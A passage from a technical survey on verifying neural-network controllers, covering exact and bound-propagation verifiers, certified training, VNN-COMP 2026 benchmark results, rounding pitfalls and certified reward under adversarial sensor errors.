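A general-purpose solver can run the same search if someone translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, start from known limits l ≤ x ≤ u on the value that enters a ReLU. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = x. Only an undecided unit, with l < 0 < u, needs an extra variable a, which can be 0 or 1:

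y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = x. With a = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the solver minimises 0.2 + y − 0.5x subject to y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. The minimum is 0.2 for both values of a.

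Solvers usually begin by letting the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation replaces the bent line of the ReLU with a triangle, whose corners in the example are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The gap at these corners is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so the minimum of the relaxed problem is 0.2 and the solver doesn't need to branch. In larger networks, the triangles of many units together give a loose bound, and the solver has to branch by fixing some of the binary variables one at a time.

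The limits l and u strongly affect how much the solver branches. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them by interval arithmetic, which is quick, and solve a linear program for tighter limits only if a unit is still undecided. On a classifier of handwritten digits, their solver visited on average about 2 search nodes per question when it computed the limits for the perturbation set alone, and about 650 when it computed them for all valid images, which also gives correct limits.

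### Intervals

Interval propagation never searches at all. It pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. For a layer z = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the lower limit of z is

W⁺l + W⁻u + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

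In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The lower limit of the gap is therefore 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. This bound is valid but does not show that the gap stays positive, because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The ReLU outputs 0 only when x is at most 0, while −0.5x reaches −0.5 only at x = 1. The interval calculation misses this because it bounds each term separately, ignoring that both depend on the same reading.

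For a smaller ball of radius ε, the same calculation gives 0.2 − 0.5ε, so intervals certify the decision for every ε below 0.4. The true gap is positive for every x, so a certified radius of 0.4 at this state reflects only the looseness of the method.

### Straight lines above and below each ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the input. In place of a range for each unit, it uses two straight lines that enclose the unit's output. An undecided ReLU with input z between l and u satisfies

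αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts at the output and works back towards the input. Wherever a ReLU has a positive weight in the gap, CROWN substitutes the lower line, and wherever the weight is negative, it substitutes the upper line. The result is one linear function of the measurements that never exceeds the true gap. Finding the minimum of this function over B(s) takes no search. If the function is c·s' + d, its minimum is

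c·s + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The ReLU in the example has weight 1, so the lower line applies:

g(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.5x = 0.2 + (α − 0.5)x

For x between −1 and 1, the minimum of the right-hand side is 0.2 − |α − 0.5|. Setting the slope α to 0 or 1 gives −0.3, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting it to 0.5 makes the two terms in x cancel and gives the exact answer, 0.2.

CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example u and |l| are equal, so every slope leaves the same area. CROWN therefore sets α to 1, and the resulting bound of −0.3 is too low to certify the decision. An older method called Fast-Lin always sets α to u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here, and does certify it. But on the large image networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN's rule gave certified radii 19% to 26%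 larger on average than Fast-Lin's. Minimising the area for each unit separately usually helps, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

CROWN needs a unit's limits l and u before it can draw the lines for that unit. It gets them by treating the unit as the output and running the same backward calculation on the layers before it. For m layers of n units each, the total work grows in proportion to m²n³, which is polynomial, even though the exact problem is NP-complete. The limits change with ε, so there is no simple formula for the largest radius that CROWN can certify. Zhang and colleagues find it by bisection, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure.

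### Tuning the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier is free to try many of them and keep the best. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjust all the slopes by gradient ascent, the procedure that trains neural networks run in the direction that increases a quantity. In the example, the bound at α = 1 is −0.3 and rises by 0.1 for each reduction of 0.1 in α, until it peaks at 0.2 when α is 0.5. The verifier can stop after any number of steps and still have a sound result. (The formula printed in the paper minimises over the slopes, but the tightest lower bound is the maximum.)

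If the limits of the hidden units stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program built from triangles. Xu and colleagues also tune the slopes used to compute those limits. This can narrow the limits, and therefore the triangles, so the bound can be tighter than that of a linear program with fixed limits. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors carry out in large batches, while linear-programming solvers are difficult to run that way.

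### Branch and bound

When the best slopes still leave a negative bound, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 removes the approximation, so the starting slope no longer matters. For x ≥ 0, the ReLU equals x and the gap is 0.2 + 0.5x. For x ≤ 0, the ReLU equals 0 and the gap is 0.2 − 0.5x. The minimum gap is 0.2 in each half, so the decision is robust.

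Plain intervals would need four pieces to complete the proof, where linear bounds needed two. On the half from −1 to 0 they give a bound of 0.2, but on the half from 0 to 1 they pair ReLU(0) with −0.5 × 1 and give −0.3. Halving the positive side gives 0.2 for the piece from 0.5 to 1, but −0.05 for the piece from 0 to 0.5. Halving the piece from 0 to 0.5 gives bounds of 0.075 and 0.2, which completes the proof.

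In the example, splitting the ReLU is the same as splitting the input. In a deeper network, a unit switches on or off along a bent surface in the input space, so a verifier that splits on this unit gets a region that is no longer a box. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give an example with two inputs x and y between −1 and 1. If the verifier has split one unit and assumes x − y ≥ 0, ordinary bound propagation cannot use this fact when it bounds another unit that receives x + y.

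Their solution adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. On the branch where a unit's input z is at least 0, subtracting βz from the gap can only lower it, so a lower bound on the gap minus βz is also a lower bound on the gap. The verifier can then minimise over the whole original box and use β to account for the split. In the example, suppose the verifier assumes x ≥ 0 but still minimises 0.2 + 0.5x over all x from −1 to 1, which gives −0.3. Subtracting βx with β = 0.5 leaves the constant 0.2. The same multiplier served as the proof for Marabou's search. As with the slopes, any β ≥ 0 is sound, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to search for the best one.

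The multipliers also help with a completeness problem. Two splits can contradict each other, so that no input satisfies both. Xu and colleagues found that bound propagation may give a negative bound for such an empty region because it does not account for the contradiction. If every ReLU has already been split, the verifier can neither split the region further nor discard it. Xu and colleagues therefore used a linear-programming solver to check for empty regions, but only when necessary. With multipliers, the bound for many empty regions rises above zero during tuning, so the verifier can discard them without the solver.

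The program α,β-CROWN combines the tuned slopes, the multipliers and branch and bound. For control problems, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to split the input box itself. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. It is usually better to cut the side with the largest product of |cᵢ| and length, where cᵢ is that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, because this variable contributes most to the bound's looseness. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

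Splitting input ranges suits controllers with few inputs. A cart-pole controller has four, and cutting each range a few times produces boxes so small that most units no longer switch between active and inactive within them. An image has thousands of pixels, and cutting the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds, so verifiers for image networks usually split units instead. In its parallel mode, Marabou splits input ranges by default only if the network has ten inputs or fewer.

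### Complete methods and the verdict "unknown"

| Method | Result for the example | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Case splitting (Reluplex, Marabou) | no x with g ≤ 0 | yes, for ReLU networks |
| Mixed-integer program | minimum 0.2 | yes, for ReLU networks |
| Interval propagation | bound −0.3 | no |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 or α = 1 | bound −0.3 | no |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0.5 | bound 0.2 | no |
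| Linear relaxation, split at x = 0 | bound 0.2 | only with exhaustive splitting and a check for empty regions |

Incomplete methods can give an exact answer, as tuned slopes do here, but they are not guaranteed to do so on another network. Whether branch and bound is complete depends on its details, and Marzari and colleagues attach a similar condition to their classification of α,β-CROWN. A verifier that splits only the input box can make its bounds as accurate as needed, so it eventually settles every question where the smallest gap is clearly above or below zero. If the smallest gap is exactly zero, it may keep splitting forever.

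α,β-CROWN first attacks the controller by following the gradient of the gap downhill from many starting points in B(s). If it finds an input with a negative gap, it reports "falsified" and returns that input. Otherwise it computes one set of bounds without splitting, and if these are positive it reports "verified". If neither step settles the question, it runs branch and bound, with further attacks on the smaller boxes. If the time limit expires first, it reports "unknown".

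"Unknown" means that the program has found neither a proof nor a violation, and it is not an estimate of risk. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that it can answer more questions if given more time. An engineer can also repeat the check with a smaller ε or a tighter method. Even if the run is unfinished, the lowest bound among all remaining boxes is a valid bound for the whole set. A final bound of −0.01 guarantees that no rival can lead by more than 0.01, although it does not certify the action.

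### Continuous actions

For a controller that outputs a force, the verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the force and compares them with the allowed range. Everett counts two minimisations for each output, one of the output and one of its negative. The bounding methods stay the same, but the upper bound is now needed too.

Suppose the function in the example outputs a force instead of a score gap. For x between −1 and 1, its true range is 0.2 to 0.7, while interval bounds give −0.3 to 1.7. Linear relaxation recovers the true range. For the upper bound, it replaces the ReLU with the line (x + 1)/2, which gives 0.2 + (x + 1)/2 − 0.5x = 0.7 for every x. For the lower bound, setting α = 0.5 gives 0.2. If the actuator must never exceed a force of 1, linear relaxation proves that it won't, while interval bounds are too loose to prove it.

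An engineer can fix the allowed range in advance, for example by limiting the force, or require the output to stay within some distance δ of its value at the true state. The force at x = 0 is 0.2, so the example satisfies the second requirement for any δ of at least 0.5.

α,β-CROWN can return its two linear functions as well as the final numbers. These say how the bounds on the force vary with each measurement, which a single range does not, and proofs about whole trajectories can make use of that information.

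### Smooth activations

Some controllers use tanh or the sigmoid function in place of ReLU. These functions are curved, so they cannot be split into two linear cases and the mixed-integer formulas do not apply. Straight lines can still bound them from above and below, and Zhang and colleagues choose these lines according to which way the curve bends. For positive inputs tanh flattens out, so a tangent lies above it and the chord between the two ends of the input range lies below it. For negative inputs the tangent lies below and the chord above. If the range includes zero, the upper line runs from the left end of the curve to a point on the positive side where it is tangent, and the lower line runs from the right end to a tangent point on the negative side.

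For inputs from 0 to 1, for instance, the chord of tanh is 0.762z and the tangent at z = 0.5 is about 0.069 + 0.786z. The two lines are between 0.07 and 0.09 apart. A ReLU that stays on over the same range has no error. The error for tanh never disappears, but halving the range cuts it to roughly a quarter, so splitting the input box still works. Li and colleagues list tanh, the sigmoid and GELU among the activations that α,β-CROWN supports, along with operations such as sine and multiplication that appear in models of moving systems. Marabou starts with a rough linear enclosure of tanh or the sigmoid. When the search returns a false counterexample, Marabou adds lines that exclude that point and searches again.

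Networks with smooth activations can have smaller certified radii than ReLU networks. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues certified an average L-infinity radius of 0.026 for a ReLU network, 0.021 for a sigmoid network and 0.012 for a tanh network, all with the same layers and similar accuracy. These radii are lower bounds, so the tanh network may have been less robust or only harder to bound.

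### Training networks that are easier to certify

How easily a network can be certified depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. The example can be rewritten with two ReLUs:

g(x) = 0.2 + 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

This is the same function, but both ReLU terms are now at least zero, so interval propagation gives the exact minimum of 0.2 instead of the −0.3 it gave with the original weights. A training procedure that rewards tight interval bounds could move from the first set of weights to the second without changing any decision.

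Certified training tries to find such weights. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of error, at the training inputs. Tjeng and colleagues describe certified training as reducing an upper limit on the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst input an attack can find, but that loss may be lower than the true worst case. The simplest version of certified training computes the upper limit from intervals. For a controller, the loss can include a penalty whenever the interval bound on a score gap falls below zero. The bound consists of sums, products and ReLUs, so the usual gradient methods can train through it. Li and colleagues note that the same is true of the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN.

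There is good evidence that certified training makes the verifier's task easier. On a digit classifier produced by certified training, Tjeng and colleagues' solver visited about 2 nodes per question, and none for at least half of the questions. Two Pong networks withstood attack, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues could certify only the one trained with guaranteed bounds. That comparison is biased towards certified training, however, because the verifier relied on the kind of bound that this network was trained to satisfy. Tjeng and colleagues suggest using complete verifiers for such comparisons, because these can determine whether a network is robust on inputs that attacks fail to break and loose bounds fail to certify.

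Another approach bounds how quickly the scores can change as the inputs change. The gap has Lipschitz constant L if changing every input by at most ε changes the gap by at most Lε. The action then cannot change for any ε below g(s)/L. In the example, the true constant is 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at x = 0. Computing the true constant of a large network is hard, so programs usually multiply bounds for the separate layers. Even in the example, adding the ReLU's slope of 1 to the other term's slope of 0.5 gives L = 1.5 and a radius of only 0.13. Zhang and colleagues warn that bounds built from the sizes of the weight matrices can be very loose. Training with a penalty on these sizes makes the bounds more useful, provided the gap does not shrink along with L. Halving all the scores, for example, halves both the gap and L, so the certified radius does not change.

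The extra requirement can reduce performance in normal operation. It caused no measurable loss in Pong, where the certified network still reached the maximum score. But a result from a game in which a network can reach the maximum is weak evidence about harder tasks, and there are two reasons to expect some loss.

First, the bounds may penalise a good controller. If training repairs the original example by cutting the coefficient of x from 0.5 to 0.1, the interval bound rises to 0.1 and certifies the decision. But the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.3 at x = −1 and rises from 0.7 to 1.1 at x = 1. If the scores are meant to estimate future reward, the network has become less accurate only to satisfy a loose bound. Tighter bounds reduce this loss of accuracy but take more computation at every training step.

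Second, robustness can conflict with the task. Suppose a controller should push left when the pole leans 0.03 radians to the left and right when it leans 0.03 radians to the right. If training requires robustness to errors of up to 0.05 radians in both states, a reading of zero could come from either one. The controller can take only one action at that reading, so to be robust it must take the same action in both states, which is wrong in one of them. A better verifier would not remove this conflict, and the loss in performance can be large where a task needs sharp changes of action.

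For continuous actions, the conflict sets a minimum on the Lipschitz constant. For example, when a pole with all its weight at the top of a one-metre rod leans slightly, gravity accelerates its fall by about 9.8 radians per second squared for each radian of lean. If the pole is momentarily at rest, a controller that directly sets the corrective angular acceleration must respond more strongly than that to bring it back, so its Lipschitz constant must exceed 9.8. With an angle error of 0.05 radians, the controller's output at the upright position must therefore vary by more than 0.49 radians per second squared in either direction. Training that forces the output into a narrower range would make the controller easy to certify but unable to hold up the pole.

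## How far neural-network verifiers scale in measured tests

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, provides a large public set of measurements on neural-network verifiers. Research groups enter verifiers, and the organisers run them all on the same questions, with hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer.

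### The ACAS Xu networks

The oldest benchmark still in use comes from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and each of the five outputs scores one turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, unlike the controllers described so far. A property gives a range for each input and a condition that the outputs must meet for all inputs in those ranges. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

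When Katz and colleagues introduced these networks as a test in 2017, Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. Its running times on them still ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies case splits on ReLUs as a major obstacle to checking larger networks.

In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Vibecheck took less than ten seconds on nearly every instance and about 18 seconds on one of the hardest. Part of the speed-up since 2017 comes from better hardware, because all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor. But graphics processors can't explain all of it, because nnenum settled 183 instances correctly on ordinary processors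 with 64 virtual cores.

Branching still matters, even on networks this small. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a quick attack and then computes bounds without branching, settled 92 of the 186 instances. Settling the other 94 required a better search or tighter bounds.

### Control benchmarks in the competition

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

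Most of the benchmarks are image classifiers or other networks that don't control anything. The table shows how many instances four of the tools solved in ACAS Xu and in five benchmarks that involve controllers or have similarly few inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
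| Cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not stated | not stated | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 |

The Cersyve instances cover a whole bounded state space instead of a small ball around one state. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system and a learned safety certificate, which is a function meant to define a set of states that the system never leaves. The verifier has to prove that this set contains only permitted states and that no single step leads out of it. NeuralSAT also settled all 12 instances, finding violations in six.

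In LSNC-ReLU, verifiers check whether a learned quantity, called a Lyapunov function, meets the conditions for proving that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. To keep the problem piecewise linear, the designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a proof covers the approximation and not the original equations. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, but the tools' results differed most on it. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 properties that hold. PyRAT and NNV found some of the 12 violations but proved none of the 68 properties.

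LinearizeNN uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Checking the controller on raw images would involve thousands of inputs, so LinearizeNN puts an image generator in front of it. The generator produces a picture from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled every instance. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so their relevance to the real aircraft depends on how well the generator imitates the camera.

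### Measurements on reinforcement-learning policies

Marzari and colleagues compare tools on ACAS Xu and on three reinforcement-learning tasks: CartPole, LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (steering an aircraft into formation with another). All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions. The questions concern sensor noise at a single decision. Many tools performed similarly on the ACAS Xu property tested but differed widely on the other tasks. As the number of questions grew, exact solvers' total time rose faster than that of tools based on bound propagation. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the exact solvers' limited use of graphics processors.

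The survey also covers the harder task of finding every state in which a policy takes an unsafe action. The table gives the share of these states that each method found and how long it took.

| Task | Exact enumeration | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100% in 6,352 s | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | – | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
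| LunarLander | – | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | – | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

On VCAS, a task in which an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid others, the exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes. PREMAP was about 500 times as fast but missed 9.2% of the unsafe region. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe were usually much faster than PREMAP, but they rely on sampling, and up to 0.5% of what they returned was wrong. Marzari helped develop both ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, so an independent comparison would be useful.

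Every state in PREMAP's map was unsafe, so the map is a good guide to where the policy needs more training. But the map is incomplete, and states outside it may be unsafe too. A monitor that took over only inside PREMAP's region for Dubins rejoin would miss more than a fifth of the unsafe region. Even on CartPole, which has only four inputs, a quarter of the unsafe region was missing after half a minute. For a decision tree, a program could compute the complete unsafe region from the leaf boxes.

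### What makes a network expensive to check

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. Five tools settled every instance of TLLVerifyBench, where the largest network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Most of that network's weights are zero, and its regular structure may also help. Most of the tools failed on LSNC-ReLU, which has only 275 parameters.

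Input dimension matters more. On two CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 3,072 inputs each, the best tool settled 80% of the instances. But problems with few inputs can also be hard, such as LSNC-ReLU, which has six.

The number of undecided ReLUs has a direct effect. A unit that receives x between 1 and 3 is always on and outputs x. The expression

ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) + 2

also equals x, but both of its units switch at x = 2. A verifier now has two undecided units to deal with, although the function is the same. A tool called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to check on this principle, by replacing settled units with undecided ones without changing what the network computes. A 2026 benchmark mixes such rewritten networks with their originals, some of which come from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled everything, but NNV fell from 95% on ACAS Xu to 48%, and a newer tool called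 Bright fell from 96% to 68%. The comparison is rough, because the mixture also contains image classifiers.

For a fixed network, a larger perturbation set usually leaves more units undecided and makes the bounds looser. Training can reverse this effect when different networks are compared. The competition report includes tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For networks trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the images with the standard width and 14.3% with a wider version. At 8/255 it ran out of time on 1.3% with either width, probably because training for the larger radius forces the network into a simpler form. Accuracy on undisturbed images also fell, from 84% to 57% for the standard-width network.

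The effect of depth is harder to isolate, because no benchmark in the competition varies depth alone. Deeper networks should be harder to verify, since each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before. For methods that map whole unsafe regions, Marzari and colleagues report that the computation required grows rapidly with both depth and input dimension.

A network's architecture can affect how hard it is to verify more than its size does. The competition includes two vision transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to weigh parts of an image against one another. They have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, a lower success rate than on CIFAR-100 classifiers with more than 30 times as many parameters. Attention multiplies quantities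 that both depend on the input and passes the results through a smooth function, so, as with tanh, splitting the problem into on and off cases is not enough.

Recurrent policies carry a memory from one decision to the next. Their actions depend on this memory as well as the current reading, so verifying them requires knowing which memory states can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods either follow the network for a fixed number of steps or assume a known model of the environment. A verifier that encloses the possible memory states in a simple shape may include some that no history could produce, and then report violations that cannot happen. None of the competition's benchmarks with a published architecture uses a recurrent network.

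### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The usual single-precision format has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 16,777,216, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart, so adding 0.2 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a controller computes the gap between two scores by adding 16,777,216 to a reading x, applying a ReLU, subtracting 16,777,216 and then subtracting 0.1. In exact arithmetic the gap is x − 0.1, so for readings from 0.2 to 0.4 it is at least 0.1 and the decision is robust. In single precision, the first addition rounds to 16,777,216 and x is lost. The gap comes out as −0.1, so the running program takes the other action at all these readings, even though the proof is valid for the formula.

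Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights, but someone could insert them to pass off an unsafe controller as verified. With ordinary weights, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the gap is close to zero. An engineer can account for these errors by requiring the certified gap to exceed a bound on the rounding error. The bound has to hold for the hardware and software in use, because different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently.

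Rounding has also caused problems in the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the referees accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. Its output may miss the unsafe condition by up to 0.0001 and still earn points, but such a counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

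The adaptive cruise control benchmark probably contains such a case. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, proving 34 and finding counterexamples for 16. PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples, so each reported at least one for a property that α,β-CROWN proved. None of the three received a penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict can depend on numerical details, because the reference program that checks the counterexamples also rounds.

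A verifier can account for rounding in its own bounds. PyRAT's developers state that it does so on CPUs, but they do not make this claim for GPUs.

### Incorrect verdicts

Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect. α,β-CROWN and CORA gave one each, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These totals include errors other than false certificates. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. On ACAS Xu, a tool called ACT received three penalties, all on properties that hold, so its mistakes were false alarms. A false "safe" verdict is more dangerous than a false alarm. It is also harder to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer.

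Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. One turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks with a single hidden layer, much like the construction in the hardness proof. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 questions correctly, although the formulas have up to 100 variables. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers. The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. On it, NeuralSAT made eight mistakes, and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, made its only mistake of the main track.

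Elsewhere a false proof can go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. Its result may be right, but the competition could not have exposed a mistake, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples and no other tool found a counterexample. The scoring also does not require a proof. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound. It still earned points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu and received no penalty. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check, which Marabou can already produce in some modes.

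### Applying the results to another controller

The results give good reason to try a complete verifier on a ReLU controller with a handful of inputs and a few hundred units. Checking a property of a single decision by such a network often takes seconds. LSNC-ReLU shows that this does not always hold, and that another tool may succeed where one has failed.

These success rates do not give the probability that a verifier will settle a question about a new controller. Benchmark designers often remove questions that a simple method can answer, and sometimes also those where an attack succeeds. For example, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 questions about the competition's six certifiably trained classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, but it settled 63% of the questions in the benchmark built from those networks, which deliberately includes many of the hardest ones. α,β-CROWN's developers also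 proposed at least seven of the 24 main benchmarks, which may favour the kinds of problem they work on.

Most teams tune their tools for the benchmarks, which an engineer with a new controller may not know how to do. SuperSimple's developer built it partly to estimate what a non-expert could achieve. SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

A solved benchmark may also cover errors too small to matter in practice. In MetaRoom, a set of networks that recognise indoor objects, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, but a robot's camera would shake by far more. An engineer therefore has to repeat the test on the actual controller, using its sensors' error sizes and a sample of the states it visits, and count how many instances end in "unknown".

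## Probabilistic certificates and certified reward under perturbation

When a verifier finds that an input error could change the action, or runs out of time and returns "unknown", the controller still has to act. The methods in this section relax the requirement that the action stay constant for every possible input. They guarantee something about reward instead, or accept a small, stated probability that the guarantee is false.

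### Choosing the best worst case

CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) computes bounds while the controller is running and uses them to choose the action. It works with a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward for each action, called the Q-value. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses bound propagation to find a lower limit on each action's Q-value across all true states that could have produced the current reading. The controller takes the action with the highest lower limit.

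Suppose a robot can drive straight or swerve around a pedestrian. At the pedestrian position its sensor reports, driving straight has a Q-value of 0.9 and swerving 0.7. Across all the positions the pedestrian might actually occupy, these values can fall to 0.1 for driving straight and 0.6 for swerving. An ordinary Q-network drives straight, but CARRL swerves because it compares these worst-case values. If no action's value can exceed 0.95 at any of these positions, swerving is at most 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 worse than the best action for the true position. Everett and colleagues call this limit a certificate of sub-optimality.

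In a cart-pole test, errors of 0.075 chosen to provoke the worst action lowered a small network's average score from 200 to 105. CARRL restored the score to 200 when set to allow for errors of 0.1. In the earlier *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, CARRL also raised the score under random noise from 141 to 180. Computing the bounds is fast for networks this small, with each cart-pole decision taking 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 without them.

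In another test, the controller steered a vehicle past a moving obstacle, and the attacker falsified the obstacle's position. CARRL reduced collisions, and average reward under attack rose as the error CARRL allowed for increased to about 0.1. The reward fell sharply when CARRL allowed for errors above about 0.2. At 2.0, the vehicle drove away from the obstacle and never reached its goal.

Loose bounds explain part of this excessive caution. In one case with a large position error, Everett and colleagues computed a bound of 0.16, but the lowest Q-value they found by sampling was 0.3. In a similar test that Everett describes, the vehicle reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 when the bounds were tighter. The looseness matters less for small errors. When CARRL allowed for errors below 0.1, it chose the same action as a slower method with tighter bounds more than 99% of the time. Caution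 can also take the vehicle into states that were rare in training, where the network's Q-values are unreliable.

Unreliable Q-values weaken the certificate too. The limit of 0.35 applies to the network's estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume equal the true optimal values. If each estimate may be wrong by up to α, the limit grows by 2α. Even correct Q-values would not guarantee the reward of a whole run under attack, because they are defined for a controller that sees the true state at every later step.

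### An attacker at every step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues call their model of false readings a state-adversarial decision process. The adversary picks a new reading from B(s) at every step.

Once the controller is fixed, the adversary faces a reinforcement-learning problem in which its actions are the false readings and its reward is whatever the controller loses. An optimal adversary would reduce the controller's reward to its worst case. A real attack may be weaker, so the reward under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case reward, while a certificate provides a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty about the controller's worst-case reward.

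Zhang and colleagues' robust training adds a penalty when a false reading in B(s) could change the controller's action, because keeping actions stable limits the loss of reward. Suppose a cart-pole controller picks its actions at random, and no false reading can shift its action probabilities by more than 0.001. After t steps, the chance that false readings have changed any action is at most 0.001t. If the controller earns one point for each step it survives, its expected loss over 200 steps is at most about 20 points.

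Training makes such stability more likely but does not guarantee it. The penalty covers only the states seen in training, and training rarely reduces it to zero everywhere, so a controller trained this way still needs a verifier or a statistical certificate.

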